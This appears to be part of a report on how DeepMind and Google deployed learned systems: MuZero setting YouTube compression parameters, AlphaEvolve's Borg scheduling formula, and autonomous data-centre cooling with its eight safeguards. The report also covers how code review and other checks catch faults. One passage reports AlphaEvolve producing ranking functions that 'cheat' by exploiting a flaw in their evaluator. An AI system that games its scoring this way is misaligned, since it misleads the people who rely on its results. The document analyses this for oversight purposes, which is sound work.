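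The feedback controller overrode some good choices as well as bad ones, which slightly reduced the savings. Even with the controller, the network kept to its bitrate target less reliably than libvpx. With a target of 512 kbps, 86% of the network's videos stayed below 520 kbps, compared with 99% of libvpx's.

The published MuZero agent avoids one source of such errors, random selection, by always taking the most probable QP. Mandhane and colleagues don't describe a feedback controller for it. Any agent of this kind can still make errors on an unusual video. A limit on total bits wouldn't have caught the slideshow fault, because a slideshow can meet its target bitrate exactly while allocating bits to the wrong frames.

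### Whether a stored video can be remade

Once MuZero has chosen the last QP, the compressed video is a fixed file that viewers' devices play without the agent, just as programs use AlphaDev's sorting algorithms without running AlphaDev. In this sense each stored video is an artifact, and YouTube can replace a bad one if it can compress the video again.

The deployment is still an online-acting one, because nobody approves each compressed video before viewers receive it.

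Remaking a video requires the original upload or another high-quality copy, because the rounding in compression destroys information. In the earlier example, a stored value of 4 with a step size of 10 could have come from 37 or 42, and the file doesn't record which. YouTube explains that it makes its versions from the upload, but doesn't say there how long it keeps the upload.

The work also takes computing time. At the 300 milliseconds per frame that Mao and colleagues measured, compressing a ten-minute video of 18,000 frames takes an hour and a half. YouTube can process many videos at once, and it has specialised chips that it describes as 20 to 33 times as efficient as its earlier system of ordinary servers. It should therefore be able to remake a few thousand videos easily, but remaking everything the agent has ever compressed would be a major project.

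Finding the affected videos may be harder than compressing them again. YouTube could find old slideshows with the same rules that it uses to identify new ones. A fault without a clear pattern would be harder to trace, unless YouTube records which version of the agent compressed each video. YouTube has not said publicly whether it recompressed any slideshows after the fix.

### What is not public

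Rawat argues that evidence of a production deployment should show what the system controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how the operators measured its effects. Rawat's examples of deployments that meet this standard are a ride-hailing dispatcher and a controller for cooling buildings, not MuZero. For YouTube, the public record clearly shows what the agent controlled and gives an average saving, but it has much less detail on Rawat's other criteria.

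Neither DeepMind nor YouTube has described how they monitor the agent's choices, for example whether they regularly compare a sample of videos with libvpx's results. They also haven't said whether they retrain the network as new kinds of video appear, what test a new version must pass, or how they would return to the old controller. It is unclear how the agent works with YouTube's specialised chips, since the published experiments used libvpx on ordinary processors.

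It is unclear whether MuZero still chooses settings for YouTube. Neither company is known to have confirmed it since June 2023, and Rawat's March 2026 survey still relies on the 2022 paper and announcement.

Version 1.16.0 of libvpx, which Debian distributes, now lets an outside controller set both the QPs and the grouping of frames, the two tasks that DeepMind gave MuZero. The Alliance for Open Media (2025), the industry group behind the newer AV1 format, has written a very similar interface for its own encoder, in which −1 again returns the choice of QP to the standard controller. Chang (2026) announced the interface's release as an experimental feature in May 2026, in *libaom v3.14.0 Pinkie Pie Released*.

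None of these files mentions MuZero, and any outside controller could use the interfaces. But the AV1 version matters for the agent because YouTube planned to support AV1 in its next generation of chips. An agent trained on VP9 has learned how VP9 responds to each QP, so it would probably need retraining and new tests before it could choose settings for AV1.

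## Google's Borg scheduler: a learned policy and readable code

MuZero's compression settings come from a neural network, which engineers can test but can't read line by line. For Borg, which assigns work to the computers in Google's data centres, Google could use either such a network or ordinary code. DeepMind tried AlphaZero on Borg and described the results in June 2023. But the solution Google is known to have put into service, by May 2024, is a formula of a few lines that a different AI system wrote.

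### Stranded resources

Every job needs processor cores and memory. If the jobs on a machine use all its memory, its free cores are stranded, because no new job can run there.

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains how Borg assigns work to machines. Borg groups machines into cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. Jobs consist of one or more tasks, and several cells receive more than 10,000 tasks a minute. For each task, Borg finds machines that meet the requirements and have enough room, scores them, and picks the best. Among other things, the score favors machines that already have the program's files and placements that spread a job's tasks so that one power failure doesn't stop them all.

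One simple way to score the fit, "best fit," fills machines as tightly as possible, which keeps others empty for large tasks but leaves little room if a task needs more than its owner expected. Another, "worst fit," spreads tasks out, which leaves room for sudden increases in load but splits the free space into pieces too small for large tasks. By 2015, Google was using a hybrid that reduced stranded resources and packed tasks about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit, so any AI system had to improve on rules that engineers had already refined.

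### AlphaZero in trials

Scheduling tasks on Borg resembles a game because each placement limits later ones and upcoming tasks are unknown. Google DeepMind compared it to multi-dimensional Tetris. It objected that one set of hand-written rules had to serve every mix of work. AlphaZero learned to recognise patterns in the incoming tasks and predict which decisions would be best in the long term. In "experimental trials", DeepMind found that AlphaZero could reduce the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%.

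DeepMind has published almost nothing else about the trials. It hasn't defined "underused" or said how much hardware was underused before the change. A 19% reduction would bring the underused share from 10% to 8.1%, or from 30% to 24.3%. DeepMind reported a reduction of "up to" 19%, so that was the best result, and it gave no average. It also hasn't published the number of cells, the length of the trials or the exact rules that AlphaZero was compared with.

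It is unclear whether AlphaZero ever assigned real tasks to machines. Verma and colleagues could not experiment on live production cells, so they tested their scheduling policies in Fauxmaster, a simulator that contains a complete copy of the code for Borg's central controller. DeepMind may have tested AlphaZero in a similar way. DeepMind also writes that systems like AlphaZero can create "individual rules" for different workloads, which could mean that the network chose a machine for each task or that it produced rules for Borg to follow. DeepMind did not announce a deployment, and no later public report on the trials is known.

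### How AlphaEvolve writes code

AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that also found the 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices, wrote the formula now in Borg. According to Google DeepMind, engineers give it a starting program, mark the parts it may change, and write an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an earlier program from its database, along with others that may offer useful ideas.
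2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the database.

This is an evolutionary search, in which programs with good scores become the starting points for new ones. The database also preserves variety so the search doesn't keep refining a single idea. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplied many proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. To save time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them.

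AlphaEvolve descends from FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system that used a language model to evolve single functions, rather than from a game-playing agent. It has no policy network trained by self-play and doesn't use Monte Carlo tree search. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, a 2025 podcast interview, Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI work for science, connects the researchers' motives to AlphaTensor. After that project, he says, they wanted to find solutions that people could interpret more easily, and data-centre scheduling was one of the practical problems they had in mind.

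### The scoring formula

An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Borg was already using and arrived at this one:

c = cores the job needs ÷ cores free on the machine

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and four machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
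|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 72 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 cores, 8 GB |
| C | 4 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |
| D | 5 cores, 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 1 core, 32 GB |

The machine with the highest score gets the job, so Borg would choose machine A if it considered nothing else. Machine D ranks last because the job would leave 32 GB of memory with only one core to use it. The terms m/c and c/m cause this low ranking. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when the job takes the same share of the free cores and the free memory, and it rises as the shares diverge. The terms c and m favour machines with more room.

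Google scored candidates in a simulator of its data centres, using historical snapshots of their workloads and capacity. Engineers then tested the finished formula on recent data not used in the search. It did better than the function in production, so Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

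This figure can't be compared with AlphaZero's 19% to judge which system packs machines better. The 0.7% is an average share of all Google's computing resources, measured in service. The 19% is the largest reduction in the proportion of underused hardware that DeepMind saw during trials, from an unknown starting point.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the formula had been in production for more than a year, and Google Cloud has since repeated the 0.7% figure in material for customers. In a May 2026 follow-up, Google DeepMind called AlphaEvolve "a core component of our infrastructure". Its examples include rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory and a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, but it gives no new figure for Borg.

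### Performance and readability

In the 2025 paper, Google DeepMind writes that it chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

The paper contains no measurements to support the claim about performance, and it doesn't identify the reinforcement learning system or link it to the AlphaZero trials. Kohli was less definite in the interview, saying that a reinforcement learning agent "might get better results" on this kind of problem but would be harder to interpret. The two statements can both be true, because Kohli was explaining why the research began, not reporting a test. Still, outsiders can't check whether Google gave up any performance for readable code.

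The formula is simple enough that anyone who can do fractions can work out the scores in the table. Oddly, machine C scores lower than A and B, even though the job would fill it exactly and leave nothing stranded. Taken alone, the formula leans towards worst fit, which Verma and colleagues found breaks up free space. The code doesn't show why this preference works. Borg's other criteria may offset it, or it may suit Google's mix of jobs.

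The variable names in the published code could also mislead a reader. The two fractions, `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, are the shares that the job would take, but their names suggest what is left after it arrives.

Other evolved code can be much harder to follow. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines two rules that FunSearch produced for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few equal containers as possible. Scheduling on Borg is a version of this problem in which each item has two sizes, cores and memory. One FunSearch rule was a list of simple conditions, and Herrmann and Pallez found that ten of its lines had no practical effect. The other rule scored each container, then subtracted the score of the container before it in the list. They could not understand this rule just by reading the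 code, so they had to run experiments. They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers that also performed better.

Readability therefore depends on which program the search finds, and AlphaEvolve can evolve programs hundreds of lines long. Engineers can have a language model grade each candidate's simplicity as part of its score. The paper doesn't state whether Google's engineers did this for Borg.

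Reading the code can also reveal when a program has exploited a flaw in its evaluator. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes such a case, in which mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for a problem in geometry. They wanted a function that measures how close a step-by-step calculation is to its goal. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found functions that "cheat" by using information about how many steps have passed. A reader can see in the code which inputs a function uses, while in a neural network the same shortcut would be spread over many parameters. The Borg formula can't cheat in this way because none of its four inputs reveals the time or the identity of the job.

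### Debugging and prediction

Kohli's main worry about a neural network was that if something breaks, "you don't know how you debug this thing". With the formula, an engineer who finds a job on an unsuitable machine can recalculate the score and see which term was responsible. Reading the formula can also reveal faults before they cause problems. If a job requested no cores, c would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. The published code doesn't guard against this, though Borg may reject such requests elsewhere. Verma and colleagues found that very small requests do occur, with 20% of lower-priority tasks asking for less than a tenth of a core.

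This advantage is smaller for faults that build up over many placements. A machine can end up with stranded memory after dozens of jobs, each placed on the machine with the highest score. Engineers would then have to replay the whole sequence, using Fauxmaster to step through past states of the cell. They could do the same if a neural network replaced the formula. Code makes the cause easier to find and change, but any change to the formula affects every later placement and needs its own test.

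A fixed neural network without search is as consistent as code. The formula's advantage is that engineers can prove things about how it will behave on inputs they have never tried. For example, if two machines have free cores and memory in the same proportion, the one with more room always gets the higher score.

No such proof shows how well the formula will pack machines when the jobs change. One of FunSearch's rules used about 2% fewer containers than best fit on lists of 500 items, but Herrmann and Pallez found that it did worse on lists shorter than 90. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five evolved rules on many kinds of bin-packing data, and Herrmann and Pallez report that many of the rules worked well only on a narrow range. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rules for deciding what to remove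 from a computer's cache. Each rule matched or beat 14 established methods on the recorded workload it was written for. Across all 105 workloads in one collection, however, the four rules written for it beat every established method on only 14% to 48% of the workloads.

Google's test on recent data reduces this risk for workloads like those of 2024, but the formula is still a single rule for all of Google's data centres. DeepMind criticised Borg's hand-written rules for the same limitation in 2023. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest generating new code whenever the workload changes. The old rule would keep running, less efficiently, until the new code was ready. Google has not said whether it has updated the formula since the rollout.

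### Ease of deployment

The case for readable code is strongest in Borg's scheduler. The formula replaces a function that Borg already had and takes only a few arithmetic operations per machine. A neural network needs more computation for every score, plus a system for training and updating it. Verma and colleagues explain that even ordinary scoring took so much computation that Borg stored scores and reused them. With measures like this, Borg usually finished a pass over the waiting tasks in under half a second.

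Google does use machine learning in Borg. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a deployed method called NILAS, in which a trained model predicts how long virtual machines (software that acts as a separate computer) will keep running. An existing scoring function still ranks the physical machines, but it uses these predictions to group virtual machines that should finish at about the same time, so that whole physical machines become empty.

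In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) combine a learned policy with readable code in another way. Their reinforcement learning agent sets the weights of eight readable scoring functions instead of placing jobs itself. In a simulator, this improved performance by an average of 33% over fixed weights. The researchers chose this approach partly because they were concerned about the safety of letting an agent make all the scheduling decisions in production.

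### Reviewed once, then left to act

Engineers could read and test AlphaEvolve's formula before deciding whether to install it, and it runs without AlphaEvolve. Once installed, it helps choose a machine for each new task. Nobody approves these choices, which number 14.4 million a day in a cell that receives 10,000 tasks a minute. The formula is therefore both an algorithm reviewed before use and part of a system that acts directly.

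The output of AlphaDev's sorting routines can be tested against a single correct answer, but a job placement can't, because whether a machine was a good choice depends on jobs that haven't arrived yet. Reviewers could therefore approve the formula without knowing how good any particular placement would be.

Google DeepMind calls the formula's decisions "effectively correct by construction" because the formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found suitable. "Correct" here means only that the job can run on the machine, and the choice may still be wasteful. This protection comes from Borg's first step rather than from the code being readable, so AlphaZero's choices would have been correct in the same sense if it had ranked the same machines.

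## Data-centre cooling: from advice to direct control

A poor choice by Borg's formula only wastes computing capacity, but a bad cooling setting could overheat Google's machines. In 2016, DeepMind announced a system that recommended cooling settings to Google's operators. By August 2018, a newer version was setting the equipment itself. This change is relevant here because DeepMind removed an existing human step and published a list of the safeguards that replaced it, although neither version is a search agent like MuZero.

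### Recommendations in 2016

Many data centres use cold water to take heat out of the air around their servers. Cooling towers then remove heat from the warmed water by evaporation, and chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool it further. If the towers do more of the cooling, they use more power but the chillers use less, and the best balance changes with the weather and the servers' load.

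Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use and pump speeds. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

A building with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 that its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. Operators then decided whether to follow the recommendations.

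The team tested the system at one working data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. Cooling used 40% less energy with the recommendations on, which reduced the overhead part of PUE by 15%. The same reduction would lower a PUE of 1.12 to about 1.10. The announcement describes the saving both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40%, and its only graph covers a single day.

### Why the human step went

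The operators reviewed every action before carrying it out. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain that the recommendations had taught the operators new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked DeepMind to remove the review step. They wanted to know whether they could save as much energy without the manual work.

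The 2018 system repeats the following steps every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system rejects combinations that break its safety limits and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
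4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings and applies them.

DeepMind has published no technical paper on this system. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the closest description, of a similar algorithm used in other buildings. That agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, predicts what each would do over the next 15 minutes, and ranks those that pass its checks. It has no policy network and doesn't plan beyond the next action.

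### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards and explain some of them only briefly. Where they don't say which fault a safeguard addresses, the table gives the one it seems designed for.

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Unreliable predictions about unfamiliar settings | Before the system chooses |
| Checks against limits in the cloud and on site | Settings outside the permitted range | Before any equipment changes |
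| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection | Throughout operation |
| Continuous monitoring | A limit broken despite the earlier checks | After settings take effect |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | A broken limit that nobody has dealt with | When monitoring detects it |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes in the equipment | While control changes hands |
| Ordinary control rules as a backup | No usable AI controller | After AI control ends |
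| Human override | Anything the other safeguards miss | Whenever an operator decides |

To estimate uncertainty, Luo and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they received the data. If the networks' predictions for a combination of settings differ widely, the agent treats that combination as risky. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), and the average prediction for some combination is 44.5°F. The agent adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions, a measure of their spread, to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.8°F and the combination passes, but if it is 0.8°F, the total is 45.3°F and the agent rejects the combination.

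The agent penalises disagreement between the networks' predictions of energy use in the same way, except in 5% of its decisions. In those, it still keeps within the limits but favours promising settings for which those predictions differ, because trying them produces useful data.

This safeguard can't detect an error that all the networks share. Luo and colleagues found that early versions of the networks often predicted from the state of the plant alone, ignoring the settings. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks could predict the records well without learning what the settings did. Ten networks trained on the same records could all have this flaw and still give similar predictions.

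The limits don't depend on the networks' confidence. The cloud system checks each instruction against a list written by Google's operators, and the on-site control system checks it again against its own list. If the first list contains an error, or an instruction changes on its way from the cloud, the second check can still stop a dangerous setting.

A setting within its permitted range can still have a bad result. In one of their buildings, Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on the settings themselves, such as the lowest temperature the agent could request from a chiller, and they could guarantee that the agent would stay within these limits. Another 24 limits applied to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water that reached the building. The agent could only predict these readings, and a change in the weather could make its predictions wrong.

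Monitoring and the automatic switch deal with such errors after they happen. Gamble and Gao don't define the "neutral state" or explain how far a reading must exceed its limit to trigger the switch. In Luo and colleagues' version, control returned to the ordinary rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted settings. The researchers or Trane Technologies, which supplied the buildings' control system, could also disable the agent by hand. Trane then had to flip a switch before the agent could take over again.

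A smooth transfer matters because cooling machinery shouldn't change speed abruptly. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a system that also avoids abrupt changes during normal operation. Google tested it separately from DeepMind's system. It adjusts fans and water valves on the server floor every 30 seconds and limits how much each can change in one step, because large changes may wear out the hardware.

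Operators can take over when a fault falls outside the written limits, but they have to recognise it first. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the system changed a cooling plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). Closer examination showed that the settings suited the conditions and saved energy. An operator who overrode every surprising choice would have lost that saving. However, a mistaken override only wastes energy, because the ordinary rules still keep the servers cool.

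DeepMind also kept the 2018 system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Gamble and Gao describe this as giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### Live tests in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to test their agent at two sites. One was a cooling plant for several university buildings, and the other was a plant for a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch, because the previous controller's effects might persist, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

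The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it broke the limits on sensor readings about as often. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the tests, so the savings might be larger in an average building. The agent saved the most in cool weather and at low loads. On hot, busy days the machines ran near full capacity, which left it fewer choices.

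The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the agent had to learn from real operation. One reading every five minutes produced roughly 10,000 training examples a month. The team had about ten times as much data from the old controller as from the agent, but eventually stopped training on the old controller's data because it varied so little. The networks did not learn how the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use until the team made this change.

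Writing down the limits was also difficult. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, so at times the agent had no permitted settings. The researchers found other mistakes in the limits by comparing the agent's choices with those of Trane's controller, which sometimes used good settings that the agent's limits ruled out.

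The plants also changed over time. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up in them, then recover when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which had a limit of 45°F. The agent learned to request 47°F from the chiller, which gave the permitted 45°F at the main sensor. This correction was useful, but an engineer who recalibrated the chiller's sensor during routine maintenance could suddenly make the same request 2°F too warm, and might have no reason to expect it.

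Hand-written rules still determined how many chillers to run, much as YouTube's engineers used hard-coded rules for slideshows. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this decision required predictions much further ahead than the agent's 15 minutes.

The agent retrained every day, so a test of one version didn't automatically apply to the next. Luo and colleagues built a set of checks based on a few dozen relationships that engineers already understood. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one when the building needs only 200 tons of cooling (a measure of how fast heat must be removed), but less when it needs 800. The checks changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with the known one. The average error across these checks became the main criterion for deploying a new model, although the researchers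 don't say whether every day's version had to pass. It was a better criterion than ordinary prediction error, which had been low even when the networks ignored the settings.

### What direct control contributed

Gamble and Gao report that the data-centre system's energy savings grew from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. They measured savings as the reduction in power needed for each ton of cooling, compared with before AI control. Over the same period, the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million.

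Removing the human step can't explain this growth, because the system was already acting directly at the start. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data, but their graph shows "trailing twelve-month" performance for a system that was less than a year old. They don't explain how they calculated the early values. If those values included months before the launch, part of the apparent improvement would come from the old months dropping out of the average. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data on the project remained unpublished.

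The 40% figure from 2016 is a cut in cooling energy during tests at one site. The 30% figure from 2018 is an average for a system running in several data centres. It uses a different measure and baseline, and reflects the deliberately narrow range of settings. The lower figure therefore does not mean that direct control worked less well than advice.

To isolate the effect of direct control, Google would have had to use the same networks throughout, with operators applying the recommendations on some days and the system acting alone on others. No such comparison is public. Direct control probably helps, since operators are unlikely to enter new settings 288 times a day, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

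Direct control can also improve the training data, which makes the two effects harder to separate. Lazic and colleagues trained one version of their controller on three hours of data, collected while deliberately varying the settings every 30 seconds, and another on a week of records from the ordinary controllers. The second version had 56 times as much data, but under comparable conditions its fan power and water cost about 7% more. Changing the settings that often for three hours would be impractical for a person following recommendations.

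The savings also grew during Luo and colleagues' tests. The researchers suggest three reasons: the agent had more data, the team fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for savings. They couldn't test these separately because comparing two versions of the agent would have required running both for long enough to cover different conditions. Their daily alternation gives good evidence that the whole system beat the ordinary controller, but it doesn't show which part was responsible.

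### Field results since 2022

Later projects have avoided learning by trial and error on working equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a controller in a simulator, using the company's sensor records and simulated conditions its data centres haven't yet experienced. Meta chose this approach because a controller trained on live equipment might break service requirements or allow unsafe temperatures.

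In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also worked without a simulator. They trained a controller on 15 to 20 months of past records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, then let it directly set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. It ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 without breaking a safety limit. The operator at first let it control only four units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. If it had failed in the first stage, most of the units would still have been under ordinary control.

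Zhan and colleagues also smoothed the controller's actions by averaging its five most recent choices to set each command. If the controller decided to raise a fan from 60% to 80% of full speed and kept to that choice, the commands would be 64%, 68%, 72%, 76% and 80%. At five-minute intervals, the last of these would come 20 minutes after the first. Averaging softens the effect of a single bad choice but delays the response to a sudden rise in heat.

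The air-cooling units became 14% to 21% more efficient. In the room with the largest gain, their power use fell from about 4.3 to 3.4 kilowatts for every 100 kilowatts used by the servers. These figures don't include the chillers that supply the cold water. The comparison is also weaker than Luo and colleagues' alternating days, because the largest gains come from comparing runs of one to just over two days in autumn with ordinary control in May. A longer test ran the new controller for 14 days and the ordinary one for the next 14, and the new controller was more efficient at every level of server load.

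The operator would not accept safety violations, so Zhan and colleagues compared their controller with riskier methods in a small test room with 22 servers. Some of those methods used little energy but let the air in front of the servers get too warm. A score based on energy alone would not show this failure.

Such field tests remain uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. It cites a field case in which a learned controller performed worse as conditions changed, and warns that simulations with simplified assumptions about load can exaggerate savings.

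## What review catches in each kind of deployment

Google's cooling system checks every instruction against written limits, whereas people read AlphaDev's sorting code before the merge and then let it run. Across the cases, engineers relied on four kinds of check:

- An exact proof shows that a result holds for every possible input.
- Tests and benchmarks run a program on chosen inputs and measure its correctness or speed.
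- Human reading means that people examine code, or a proposed action, before it takes effect.
- Observation in service means watching a system's results once people depend on it.

| Case | Main check | Who | When | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's algorithms | Exact proof | Anyone with a computer | Before use | The definition of matrix multiplication |
| AlphaDev's sorting code | Complete tests, then human reading | DeepMind, then libc++ developers | Before the merge | Correct order, speed and the library's own rules |
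| MuZero's compression settings | Published benchmark on 3,062 clips | DeepMind | Separate from the launch | Results of the ordinary VP9 controller |
| Borg's scoring formula | Simulation, then observation in service | Google | Before and after the rollout | The scoring function already in use |
| Cooling system from 2018 | Automatic limits and monitoring | Software, with operators able to step in | Every five minutes, and continuously | Limits written by the operators |

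Of the tasks in this report, only matrix multiplication and sorting have one right answer. DeepMind and Google compared the YouTube agent and the Borg formula with older programs, so success meant doing better on average. A system can do better on average and still handle a rare kind of input badly, as MuZero, the YouTube agent, did with slideshows.

### Which check found which fault

| Fault | What revealed it | What had missed it |
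|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's code copied comparators | Human reading | Complete tests of the algorithm, and a library test for this very mistake |
| AlphaDev's code was slow with complicated comparators | Human reading | Complete tests, and benchmarks with simple comparators |
| AlphaDev's code was slower for optional integers on ARM | A benchmark that a reviewer had prompted | Earlier benchmarks on plain numbers |
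| The bitset patch could read outside a list | Unclear, but after release | Human reading and benchmarks |
| A 2023 change switched off the fast partition | An engineer tracing a slowdown, 20 months later | Human reading and tests of the output |
| The 2024 repair slowed sorts of short lists | Users' own programs | Human reading |
| MuZero gave slides too few bits | Not public | Unknown |

The tests for AlphaDev's code covered every case their designers had in mind, but all three faults lay outside those cases. The 13 test lists of three numbers include every order and every kind of tie. But the C++ version also accepts decimal numbers, which include a value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero. Every "less than" comparison with NaN is false. Danila Kutenin's conference slides, *cppcon sort 2023* (2023), use the list 3.0, NaN, 4.0 in a question about what a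 sort can handle. NaN appears to tie with both numbers, although 3.0 is less than 4.0, and none of the 13 test lists has this pattern. C++ programmers are responsible for keeping such lists away from the sort.

Benchmarking also requires deciding which inputs matter most. *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022), the proposal for the bitset partition, reported that the new code halved the time for long random lists but took 45% longer on 262,144 integers already in ascending order and 95% longer on a list of the same length that repeated one value. One participant argued that random lists are more common in practice and that the others sort very quickly anyway. With random lists given 10 to 1,000 times as much weight as the others, the proposal's final benchmarks showed an average gain of about 15%.

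Dionne accepted the patch in November 2022, more than seven months after its submission, and called the weights "the missing link". Engineers then found that the patch would make Chrome for Android about 65 kilobytes larger. Despite this attention to speed and size, the patch shipped with the fault that let a mistaken comparator read outside the list.

Monitoring a system in use can reveal mistakes that small tests miss, but users suffer the consequences. According to Kutenin's slides, bad comparators, which often work on short test lists, cause an outage somewhere at Google every few months. Somebody must also compare the results with what the system should achieve. The 2023 slowdown lasted so long partly because every list still came out in the right order.

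### What people notice when they read code

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small slips in logic, such as an unusual case the author overlooked. Suggestions for cleaner or more readable code made up 29% of the comments, and five comments concerned security.

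These shares don't show how many defects the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained. A low share could mean the code was good, but the interviews suggest another explanation. Reviewers said understanding a change was the hardest part of the work, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed.

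In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied code review at Google using 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. They too found that catching bugs was important, but less so than other purposes, such as keeping code consistent with shared norms.

The libc++ review fits this pattern. Its first corrections concerned names and style, and its most valuable ones came from people who knew the library well. The reviewer who noticed the copied comparators had told Gelmi on 26 January that they had only "glanced briefly" at the code. They may have read it more closely later, but finding the fault required knowing libc++'s rules more than knowing sorting algorithms.

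People may also accept a machine's answer too easily. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed wrong advice even when trustworthy instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better. The operators who reviewed DeepMind's cooling recommendations in 2016 had a similar task, but it isn't known how often they rejected one.

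Reviewing AI-written code also takes time that its users may not notice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent part of their time reading code they then rejected. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, and the trial measured time rather than missed faults, but it still shows that people can misjudge how much time AI-written code saves them.

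### LLVM's rules for AI-written code

LLVM, whose developers reviewed AlphaDev's routines, adopted a policy on AI tools in January 2026. The accompanying message, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, describes a growing number of "nuisance contributions" written with language models during 2025.

Under LLVM's policy, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model produces before asking others to look at it. They count as the authors, take full responsibility, and should be able to answer questions during the review. They must also label contributions that contain substantial amounts of generated material. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval and automated tools that publish review comments nobody has checked. It makes one exception, for a program that maintains certain build files.

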